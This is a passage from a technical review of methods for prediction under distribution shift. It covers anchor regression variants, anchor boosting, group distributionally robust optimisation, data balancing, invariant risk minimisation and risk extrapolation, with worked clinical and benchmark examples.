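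DRIG's weakness is that it needs a suitable reference environment. At gamma = 5 the objective in the example is 2.5R₁ − 1.5R₀, so DRIG extrapolates from the reference past the second hospital. If a fixed reference varied more than the others in some direction, an expression like this could fall without limit. Analysts can check the condition, because it is equivalent to the same ordering of the second-moment matrices of X and Y in the data. Untreated cells are a natural reference in a laboratory experiment, but there may be none among hospitals, and Shen and colleagues note that the condition fails in their intensive-care application. However, they prove the guarantee under a weaker condition, which replaces the single reference with a group of less perturbed environments.

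### Score residuals for classification

Many clinical predictions concern events, such as whether a patient's kidneys will fail. The model then produces a probability, and squared error is no longer the natural loss. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, replace it with the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. They replace the residual with the *score residual*, the derivative of a case's log-likelihood with respect to a constant added to the model's score for that case. Their objective is

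−(1/n) Σᵢ log-likelihoodᵢ + ξ (1/n) ‖P_A r‖²

where r is the vector of score residuals and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. With an environment label as the anchor, the penalty is ξ times the average squared mean score residual. For a linear model with normal errors of constant variance, the score residual is the ordinary residual divided by its standard deviation, and the method reduces to anchor regression with ξ = (γ − 1)/2.

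In logistic regression, the score residual is the outcome, coded 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. Its mean in a hospital is the observed rate minus the average prediction. The death rate is 15.8% in the Dutch hospital and 5.5% in eICU, so a model with an average prediction of 10% in both would have mean score residuals of 0.058 and −0.045. The penalty favours models that bring both means closer to zero.

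The probit model uses a different curve. It sets the probability of an event to Φ(f), where f is the score and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With y coded as 1 or −1 and φ the normal density, the negative log-likelihood of a case is −log Φ(yf) and its score residual is

r = y φ(f) / Φ(yf)

The two models differ most on confident mistakes. The table gives the score residual of a patient without the event as the score rises.

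| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | −0.80 | −1.53 | −2.37 | −3.28 |
| Logistic | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.88 | −0.95 |

The logistic residual can't go below −1, so its square levels off and the penalty hardly changes as a bad prediction gets worse. The probit residual keeps growing roughly in proportion to the score, much like an ordinary residual.

For a single case, the logistic loss with a penalty weight of (γ − 1)/2 stops being convex once γ exceeds 2, meaning that it curves downwards in places, while the probit loss stays convex. Algorithms that divide the slope of a loss by its curvature to choose the next step can move towards a maximum where the curvature is negative, so Londschien and colleagues chose the probit model for anchor boosting.

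They describe the probit objective as convex and illustrate this with one observation, but convexity can fail when an environment contains both outcomes. For example, an environment might have two patients, one with the event and a score of 0, and the other without it and a score of 3. The second patient makes the mean score residual strongly negative, and the loss curves downwards in the first patient's score once gamma exceeds about 10. The probit model therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

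Little of the worst-case guarantee remains. Kook and colleagues prove that if the mean score residual depends linearly on the anchor, an infinite penalty keeps it the same under any intervention on the anchor. They prove nothing about the residual's variance or the highest loss. With hospital labels the linearity condition always holds, but only because the labels cover only the training hospitals. A valid instrument also no longer yields the causal coefficient. Kook and colleagues also warn that very large shifts can push nearly all cases into one class, especially when there are only two.

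Their main application has a numerical outcome, house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with towns as the anchor. They left out one town at a time. A moderate penalty improved the log-likelihood in the three towns that were hardest to predict and lowered it in most of the others. One would expect this trade-off from the linear theory, although the theorem doesn't cover these models.

### One iteration of anchor boosting

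A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by a series of questions about the inputs, and predicts one value for each leaf. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the sum of the earlier ones. Londschien and colleagues apply it to the anchor loss

½ ‖y − f‖² + ½ (γ − 1) ‖P_A(y − f)‖²

where f is the vector of current predictions, which all start at the average outcome. With an environment label as the anchor, one iteration goes as follows.

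1. Compute the negative gradient of the loss. For each case it is the residual plus (γ − 1) times the mean residual of the case's environment.
2. Fit a tree that predicts these values from the inputs. The environment label is not among the inputs, so the tree can only use differences between environments that show up in X.
3. Keep the tree's leaves but replace their values with those that minimise the anchor loss. With g for the gradient, M for the matrix that records each case's leaf, and H = I + (γ − 1)P_A for the matrix of second derivatives, the new values are −(MᵀHM)⁻¹Mᵀg.
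4. Multiply the tree by a learning rate, usually 0.1, and add it to the model.

Suppose there are four patients in two hospitals, and gamma = 4. The mean residual is 2 in hospital A and −2 in hospital B, so step 1 adds 6 to each residual in A and subtracts 6 from each residual in B. Suppose also that the only split the inputs allow is between the last patient and the other three.

| Patient | Residual | Negative gradient | Leaf | Leaf value | Residual after a full step |
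|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B1 | −1 | −7 | 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| B2 | −3 | −9 | 2 | −4.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary boosting would set the leaf values to the average residuals, 1 and −3, leaving mean residuals of 1 and −1 in the two hospitals. The values 1.5 and −4.5 reduce these means to 0.5 and −0.5 but increase the sum of squared residuals from 8 to 11. The two leaf values have to be calculated together because hospital B has patients in both leaves, and the value of one affects how much the other should correct.

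A simpler algorithm would set each leaf's value to its average negative gradient, here 3 and −9. These values overshoot so far that a full step leaves the anchor loss unchanged. Londschien and colleagues first tried this approach and found that the best learning rate depended strongly on gamma. At gamma = 50 and above, the algorithm diverged even with learning rates of 0.001 or less. An earlier proposal for anchor boosting, in the review *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, also lacked the second-order step.

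For a numerical outcome, the loss is quadratic, so step 3 finds the exact minimum for the given leaves. For classification, the same iteration uses the probit loss and its derivatives, and step 3 only approximates the minimum. The extra computation is modest, and fitting 1,000 trees to a million observations with 100 inputs and six environments took 30 to 60 seconds on a machine with 32 processor cores.

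### Extrapolation by trees and linear models

The linear theorem doesn't apply to anchor boosting. Its proof needs the residual to change in proportion to the shift, so that small shifts in training determine the effect of larger ones. The residual from a sum of trees doesn't change this way, and the training data don't determine the right prediction outside their range. Apart from a preliminary result on constant risk at infinite gamma, Londschien and colleagues know of no guarantee for the method. Gamma is therefore a tuning parameter, and no longer sets the squared size of the shifts covered by a guarantee. In the intensive-care data, its benefit varied between target databases.

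Trees and linear models also make different errors under large shifts, because a linear model extrapolates with a constant slope, while a tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its outermost split. In the small model, suppose that a boosted model predicts 7 for all X above 4, the edge of its training data. A shift of 10 raises the average outcome to 10, so the boosted model is too low by 3. OLS, with its slope of 5/3 from the original two environments, predicts 16.7 on average and is too high by 6.7. At a shift of 40, the boosted model has the larger error, 33 compared with 26.7 for OLS. The causal coefficient has a mean error of zero at both shifts.

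Constant extrapolation therefore limits how extreme the predictions can be, but not how large the errors can be. It helps when an extreme input is a recording error, such as a laboratory value in the wrong unit, or when the true effect levels off, but it does harm when the outcome keeps changing with the input.

### Augmented data and learned embeddings

The anchor idea can be applied to neural networks by augmenting their training data. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, group the cases into clusters, use the clusters as anchors and generate altered copies of the data with randomly drawn values of gamma. They rescale the anchor regression transformation so that each copy lies on the line through the original case and its cluster's centre, at the original distance from the centre divided by the square root of gamma. At gamma = 4, the copy lies halfway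 to the centre. Inputs and outcome are transformed in the same way, which roughly preserves a nonlinear relation between them if the clusters are small.

Schneider and colleagues write that their method inherits the generalisation properties of anchor regression. The theorem doesn't support this, because clusters computed from the data are not exogenous and the networks are not linear. The researchers found the method competitive with or better than other ways of augmenting regression data, with marginal gains on some datasets.

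A guarantee is easier to obtain when the only nonlinear part of the model is an embedding, a transformation of the inputs that feeds into a linear model. If the transformed inputs and the outcome follow the linear structural model, the anchor regression theorem applies to them directly. Londschien and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sola, Bühlmann and Shen for robustness guarantees with nonlinear embeddings. Such a guarantee covers shifts that are additive after the transformation, even if they are not additive in the original measurements.

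## Group distributionally robust optimisation

Anchor regression and DRIG can protect against shifts larger than those in the training data, but their guarantees depend on a linear model. Group DRO works with any model, including a neural network, but it protects only against changes in the proportions of the training groups.

A group can be an environment, such as a hospital, or any other labelled part of the data, such as surgical patients. With m groups, and R_g(f) for the risk of predictor f in group g, group DRO solves

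minimise over f the maximum of R_g(f) over g = 1, …, m.

It needs the group labels in training but not for prediction.

### The worst mixture of the training groups

Suppose a new population contains the same groups in different proportions, with a share q_g of its cases from group g. The risk of f in that population is

Σ_g q_g R_g(f)

The highest group risk is the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the training groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest one, and it equals the highest one when the worst group makes up the whole population. This holds for every predictor and loss, and it requires no causal model.

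A common alternative is to protect against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) object that these can include implausible distributions, which make the model too pessimistic. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead protects against mixtures of known groups, which can differ a great deal from the training data, but only in ways the analyst has specified.

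The guarantee covers subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups change. Suppose predictor one has risk 0.10 on surgical patients and 0.30 on all others, while predictor two has risk 0.20 on both. In the Dutch data, where 72% of admissions were surgical, predictor one has the lower risk (0.156). In eICU, where only 19% were surgical, its risk rises to 0.262. Group DRO selects predictor two, whose risk is 0.20 whatever the share of surgical patients. The guarantee assumes that patients in each group at a new hospital resemble those in the same group in training.

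Group DRO's guarantee does not cover a hospital outside the mixtures of the training environments. In the small model with a hidden confounder, each coefficient has equal risk in the two training environments, v = 1 and v = −1, so group DRO returns the OLS coefficient. That coefficient's risk is 3.67 in every mixture but 7.22 in a hospital with v = 3. That hospital is not such a mixture, because the average X in a mixture lies between −1 and 1.

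The choice of groups determines how large the set of mixtures is. If the groups are hospitals, no mixture has a higher share of surgical patients than the training hospital with the highest share. If the analyst splits each hospital into surgical and other patients, the mixtures include every share from 0 to 100%. However, finer groups contain fewer cases, so their risks are harder to estimate.

### Why fixed weights may not be enough

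A simpler approach is to choose a weight for each group and minimise the weighted average loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, and the parameters range over a closed and bounded convex set, then for some choice of weights the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss. However, finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

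For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. The following simplified version of their counterexample has three possible models and two groups.

| Model | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose model 1 has a loss of 0 in group A and 1 in group B, model 2 has a loss of 0.6 in both, and model 3 has a loss of 1 in group A and 0 in group B. Group DRO selects model 2 because its worst-group loss is the lowest. If group A has weight w and group B has weight 1 − w, the weighted losses of the three models are 1 − w, 0.6 and w. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so weighted training always selects model 1 or model 3. With a convex loss, a model halfway between models 1 and 3 would have a loss of at most 0.5 in both groups.

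### The online algorithm

Group DRO can be seen as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the group weights q to maximise the weighted loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues starts with equal weights, then repeats four steps that update the model and the weights a little at a time.

1. Draw a group at random, each with probability 1/m, and draw a training case from it.
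2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the loss is that of the current model on the case and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss on that case, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

The table follows three updates for three hospitals with η = 0.5. The losses are invented.

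| Step | Hospital drawn | Loss | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | C | 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 2 | A | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 3 | C | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

In step 1, the weight of C becomes 0.333 × e¹ = 0.906. The weights then add up to 1.573, and dividing by this sum gives 0.58 for C and 0.21 for each of the others. The low loss in step 2 hardly changes the weights. If the gradients are the same size, the case from C in step 3 moves the parameters more than three times as far as the case from A did in step 2.

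Each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of η times the total loss from that group so far. Hospital C has a total loss of 3.6 and B has none, so the ratio of their weights is e^1.8, or about 6. If C's loss later falls below that of the other hospitals, its weight will shrink again.

An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so their algorithm changes the group weights gradually. Its running time differed from ordinary training's by less than 5% for the same number of passes through the data.

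Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that a high loss does not always mean the model could do better, so group DRO may put most of its weight on a group that is merely hard to predict.

### Convergence and the number of cases needed

Let the error of a model be the difference between its highest group risk and the lowest value that any model could achieve. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that after T steps, the average of the parameters over all steps has an expected error of at most

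2m √( 10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T )

where B_Θ bounds the size of the parameters, B_∇ the gradient of the loss and B_ℓ the loss itself. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. To bring the error down to ε, the algorithm needs a number of cases of order m² log m / ε².

One factor of m arises because the algorithm samples each group in only one of every m steps, which makes its estimates of the group risks noisy. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) remove this factor in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* by drawing one case from every group at each step, and reach an error of ε with order m log m / ε² cases. They obtain the same rate with a single case per step by treating the choice of group as a bandit problem, in which a learner sees only the result of the option it tries. Any algorithm needs at least order m / ε² cases,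 so this rate can be improved by at most a factor of order log m. With 20 hospitals, the new bound is one-twentieth of the old one, ignoring constants.

Groups usually differ in size, and Zhang and colleagues also bound each group's error separately. Their method draws larger batches from larger groups and gives each group's risk its own scale factor. If the smallest hospital has 100 patients, the bound for a hospital with n patients shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, until n reaches 100², or 10,000.

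Researchers in *multi-distribution learning* study how many cases any method needs to find a classifier whose highest error over k groups is within ε of the best possible. This number depends on the VC dimension d of the class of classifiers, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, described a gap between the known bounds. The lower bound was of order (d + k ln k)/ε², while the best upper bound had an extra term that grew with dk or with 1/ε⁴.

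*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) closed the gap with an algorithm that needs about (d + k)/ε² cases, ignoring factors that grow slowly. If d is 1,000 and there are 20 groups, the algorithm needs about 1,020/ε² cases, compared with about 20,000/ε² for learning each group separately. Each extra group requires roughly as many cases as measuring one given classifier's error in that group to within ε, which is far fewer than learning a classifier from scratch.

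The saving depends on choosing which groups to sample. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) notes that drawing the same number of cases from each of k groups, without looking at results along the way, requires more than k log|H| / ε² cases for a finite class of |H| classifiers. An adaptive method draws more cases from the groups that prove difficult. A hospital network can do this if it can commission new labels, but not for a small hospital that has already supplied all of its records.

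### Networks that fit every training example

These bounds assume a fresh case at every step. In practice, a network passes through the same training set many times, and a large one can fit all of it. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, so the same model nearly minimises both the average training loss and the highest group loss. The group weights have little effect because they multiply losses that are all near zero, and errors in the worst group appear only on new cases.

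Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem on three datasets in which a misleading attribute usually accompanies the correct label. They treated each combination of label and attribute as a separate group.

- Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.
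- In CelebA, the task is to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the misleading attribute is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction. Pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first make up 1,521 of 206,175.

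The experiments used ResNet50, an image network, and BERT, a language model, both old and small by current standards. The table gives the test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | | |
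| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, every network correctly classified at least 99% of its worst group in the training data. On new data, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say the same of Waterbirds, but their figures show a gain of 17 points there, so group DRO can still help when networks fit the training data almost perfectly.

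Regularisation restores the difference between the two objectives by preventing a perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on the squared size of the network's weights from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The networks could then no longer fit all the training data, and those trained with ERM made their errors in the small groups, where errors add little to the average loss. On Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Most of this advantage carried over to new images because the penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy.

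Early stopping has a similar effect. After one pass through the images instead of 50 or 300, group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not. Average accuracy fell by about 1 to 3 points.

Even with a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test data, while the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this loss to each group's training risk and minimise the maximum of

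R̂_g(f) + C/√n_g

where R̂_g is the average training loss in group g, n_g is the number of cases in it, and C is a constant chosen on validation data. At C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. The network must therefore fit the small group more closely before its attention turns elsewhere.

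The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 3 points. At C = 4, the adjustment overcompensated, improving the small groups at the expense of the large ones. The same term would not affect ERM, because it only adds a constant to the average loss.

### Balancing the groups

Part of the benefit of group DRO comes from giving small groups more influence, which methods that need less computation also do. *Reweighting* draws training cases so that every group appears equally often. *Subsampling* discards cases at random until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains as usual. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

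Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods with group DRO in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. The table shows their worst-group accuracies beside the best ones Sagawa and colleagues reported after tuning all their methods.

| Experiment | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
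|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| | Reweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| | Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| | Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

On the two image datasets, group DRO beat ERM by 28 and 41 points in the earlier experiments but by only 2 and 7 in the later ones. Most of the change comes from ERM, whose scores rose by 22 and 32 points, probably because Idrissi and colleagues tuned it over a wider range of settings. Group DRO's advantage over balancing also disappeared on Waterbirds and was within the margin of error on CelebA. On a fourth dataset, made up of online comments that may be toxic, reweighting reached 72.0% and group DRO 69.9%. Subsampling was about seven times faster than group DRO.

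The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO led by 8.4 points in the later experiments, almost as much as it led ERM in the earlier ones. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the misleading words help with only a small proportion of the sentence pairs. The words occur in about 7% of the training pairs. Reweighting multiplies the smallest group's influence by about 23, and Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised that group at the expense of the others. Group DRO's weights depend on loss rather than group size, so a small group that is easy to fit does not keep a large weight.

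Discarding 95% of the data can help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains this for linear support vector machines, which place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training cases. If the inputs have heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme cases than a small one, and these tilt the boundary towards the misleading attribute. Balancing the groups makes their extremes similar and lowers the worst-group error. Neural networks may behave differently, but the result shows that more data from a large group can increase this error even in a simple model.

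### Retraining the last layer

Balancing can also come after ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed *deep feature reweighting*, which keeps a trained network fixed except for its final linear layer and refits that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. A network trained on Waterbirds may have learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds, with the last layer giving too much weight to the backgrounds. In that case, a small balanced set can be enough, because only a linear classifier needs fitting. If the network never learned to recognise the birds, refitting the last layer cannot help.

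Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. Their tests were harder than most earlier ones because they used little data and had a very strong misleading correlation in both the training and validation data. The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It generates slightly altered images that flip the network's decision and adds them to the training data.

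There are two reasons for caution about this ranking. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the misleading attribute, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it throughout training. Bender also helped develop the method that did best.

They could not choose settings reliably with so few minority cases in the validation set, and this problem is likely to arise more widely. If a minority group has 10 validation cases and a model classifies 80% of such cases correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 13 points, larger than most of the differences between methods in the table above. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds by placing each kind of bird equally often on land and water in the validation images, and they warn that tuning would be noisier without this balance.

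Privacy protection creates another difficulty for small groups. Training methods that protect individual records commonly cap each case's gradient and add noise, but the cap can undo the larger weight that group DRO gives to a small group. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) draw more cases from the groups with high weights instead of multiplying their gradients, and adjust the cap to keep the privacy guarantee. They report much higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, without lowering average accuracy.

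### Uncertainty within groups

The mixture guarantee requires each group to have the same distribution in a new population as in training. But a hospital's patients change over time, and 56 images represent a group only roughly. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore allow each group's distribution to vary within a set of similar distributions. They measure similarity by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Their robustness set contains every distribution within distance ε_g of the training data in group g, and every mixture of such distributions.

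This set also includes distributions that are not mixtures of the training groups. If each patient in a new hospital matches a patient in group g except for having a blood pressure 5 mmHg higher, the new hospital is at most 5 units from that group. The guarantee covers it if ε_g is at least 5.

Finding the worst distribution within a given distance is too hard when the model is a neural network, so Konti and colleagues penalise distance instead of limiting it. For each training case, the algorithm searches for an altered case that has a high loss but is not too far from the original. It averages the penalised losses in each group, raises the weights of the groups where this average is high, and takes a gradient step. The researchers report better results than ERM and ordinary group DRO on financial data.

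A linear model shows what the extra protection amounts to. With absolute error as the loss, a single input with coefficient b, and changes only in that input, the highest risk within distance ε_g of group g is

R̂_g(b) + ε_g |b|

because moving the input by one unit changes the error by at most |b|. The protection is thus a penalty on the size of the coefficient. If ε_g is larger for smaller groups, whose data are less reliable, it resembles a combination of the two remedies for overfitting that Sagawa and colleagues used, a penalty on the weights and a term that grows as the group shrinks. The training data do not determine how large ε_g should be to cover future changes, so the analyst has to choose it.

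### Missing group labels

Recording the background of every photograph, or the reason for every admission, takes work, and often nobody knows in advance which attribute the model will wrongly rely on. Approximate groups can still be useful. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the correct groups were used and 37.8% for ERM.

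Other methods infer the groups from a model's mistakes. *Just Train Twice* first trains a network briefly, assuming it will rely on the misleading attribute and misclassify examples where that attribute points to the wrong class. It then trains a second network on data in which the misclassified examples are repeated many times. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, the method's worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, only slightly above the 73.5% of ERM. Reweighting the classes, which needs only class labels, reached 76.2%, and group DRO, with full group labels, reached 80.5%.

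Idrissi and colleagues selected the models behind all of these figures by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. When they used average validation accuracy instead, the four-dataset average fell by 19.7 points for Just Train Twice, 15.6 for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Group labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training it, and an analyst who can label only a few cases should probably start with the validation set.

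Delzer and Bender tested spectral relevance analysis, a different way of finding groups. It computes, for each image, a map of the regions that influenced the network's decision, and then clusters these maps. An analyst can then label a whole cluster at once, for example all the images in which the network relied on a watermark. The technique worked poorly when the misleading feature was complex or the minority group was very small.

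## Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

Invariance penalties are meant to protect against environments outside the mixtures that group DRO covers. They favour predictors that rely on a relation between inputs and outcome that is the same in every training environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies, while the shape of a cow stays the same. A classifier that relies on grass may fail on cows at the beach.

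### One final predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a final predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. It solves

minimise over Φ and w the sum Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ),
subject to: w has the lowest risk of all final predictors on the features Φ(X), in every training environment e

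where w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimisation. Every candidate Φ requires a search for the best w in each environment.

With squared error, the best w is the average outcome given the features. The constraint therefore requires that cases with the same features have the same average outcome in every environment where those features occur. How common the features are, and how much the outcome varies around its average, can still differ between environments.

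An example from Arjovsky and colleagues has one input that causes the outcome and one that results from it:

X₁ = σε₁
Y = X₁ + σε₂
X₂ = Y + ε₃

The noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Regressing on both X₁ and X₂ gives coefficients of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regressing on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both, so IRM keeps X₁ and discards X₂. ERM mainly uses X₂, which lowers the risk to just under 1, compared with 10 and 20 for X₁ alone. But if a new environment changes how X₂ arises, the ERM predictor's risk has no upper limit.

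### From two levels to one penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues simplified the problem in four steps to make it practical for neural networks.

1. Replace the constraints with a penalty. The obvious choice is the squared distance between w and the best final predictor in each environment, but this jumps at the solution. If the features are X₁ and cX₂, the best coefficient on cX₂ grows without limit as c approaches 0.
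2. Use the slope of each environment's risk with respect to w instead. If the risk is convex in w, the slope is zero exactly when w is the best choice, and it changes smoothly with Φ.
3. Fix w. Otherwise, halving the features and doubling w would leave every prediction the same but cut the squared slope to a quarter.
4. Set w to the number 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single multiplier allows the same invariant predictors as a longer w.

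The resulting method, IRMv1, minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ( dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With squared error, the slope is −2Eₑ[Φ(X)(Y − Φ(X))]. It is zero in an environment if multiplying all the predictions by a common factor could not lower the risk there. Squaring a slope estimated from a small batch of cases would overstate it, so the implementation multiplies the slopes from two separate batches.

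In the example, X₁ and the constant 0 are the only linear predictors with zero penalty in both environments, and the constant has higher risk. The pooled OLS predictor has a total risk of 1.9 and a total squared slope of 0.69, while X₁ has a total risk of 30 and a slope of zero. The penalty weight λ must therefore exceed about 41 for X₁ to have the lower objective.

IRM does not recover causal coefficients when a hidden confounder affects the inputs that cause the outcome. In the model with X = v + H + εX and Y = X + 2H + εY, the causal predictor leaves a residual of 2H + εY, which is correlated with X. The slope of its risk is −4 in every environment, so it violates the constraint, even though it is the minimax solution for unlimited shifts of X. In the same model, OLS has zero penalty if the training shifts are 1 and −1. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming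 that the noise in the outcome is independent of the stable features.

### The coloured-digits experiment

The best-known demonstration of IRM uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but used the opposite colour with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. A classifier that uses only the colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A classifier that identifies every digit correctly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in all three.

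A small network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. With IRMv1, accuracy was 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment, close to the 73.5% and 73.0% of a network trained only on greyscale images.

The test accuracy reported for IRMv1 is optimistic because its settings were chosen to give the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*). The IRMv1 result shows that the penalty can remove a misleading feature with good settings, but an analyst without test data has no established way of choosing λ.

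### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare risks instead of slopes. Their minimax version changes group DRO by letting the mixture weights, which still add up to 1, fall to a negative number q_min. For m environments, the highest weighted risk is

(1 − m q_min) maxₑ Rₑ + q_min Σₑ Rₑ

At q_min = 0 this is the group DRO objective. With two environments and q_min = −1, it is the higher risk plus the difference between the two risks, which extrapolates the increase from the easier environment to the harder one by another step of the same size. Suppose predictor one has risks of 0.10 and 0.20, and predictor two has risks of 0.22 and 0.24. Group DRO selects predictor one because its highest risk is lower (0.20 versus 0.24), but predictor two has the lower extrapolated risk (0.26 versus 0.30).

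In the coloured-digits experiment, extrapolation can reproduce the risk in the test environment exactly. Any predictor's risk is a linear function of the probability of the opposite colour, and the test probability is a weighted sum of the two training probabilities, 0.9 = 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1. With q_min = −7, the objective therefore includes the test risk. In general, negative weights can produce negative probabilities, and then the extrapolated risk doesn't belong to any real environment.

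Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler, more stable and more effective. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) minimises

Σₑ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

where β is the penalty strength. It can accept a higher risk in the easiest environment to bring the risks closer together. On the coloured digits, with the settings from the IRM experiment, V-REx reached 68.7% in the test environment and the minimax version 66.1%, compared with 22.3% for group DRO.

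Equal risks across environments can identify the causes of the outcome when the inputs include all the causes, the environments differ by interventions on the inputs, and the outcome is equally predictable at every value of the inputs. For a linear model, Krueger and colleagues prove that three distinct interventions on each input are enough, or 60 for 20 inputs.

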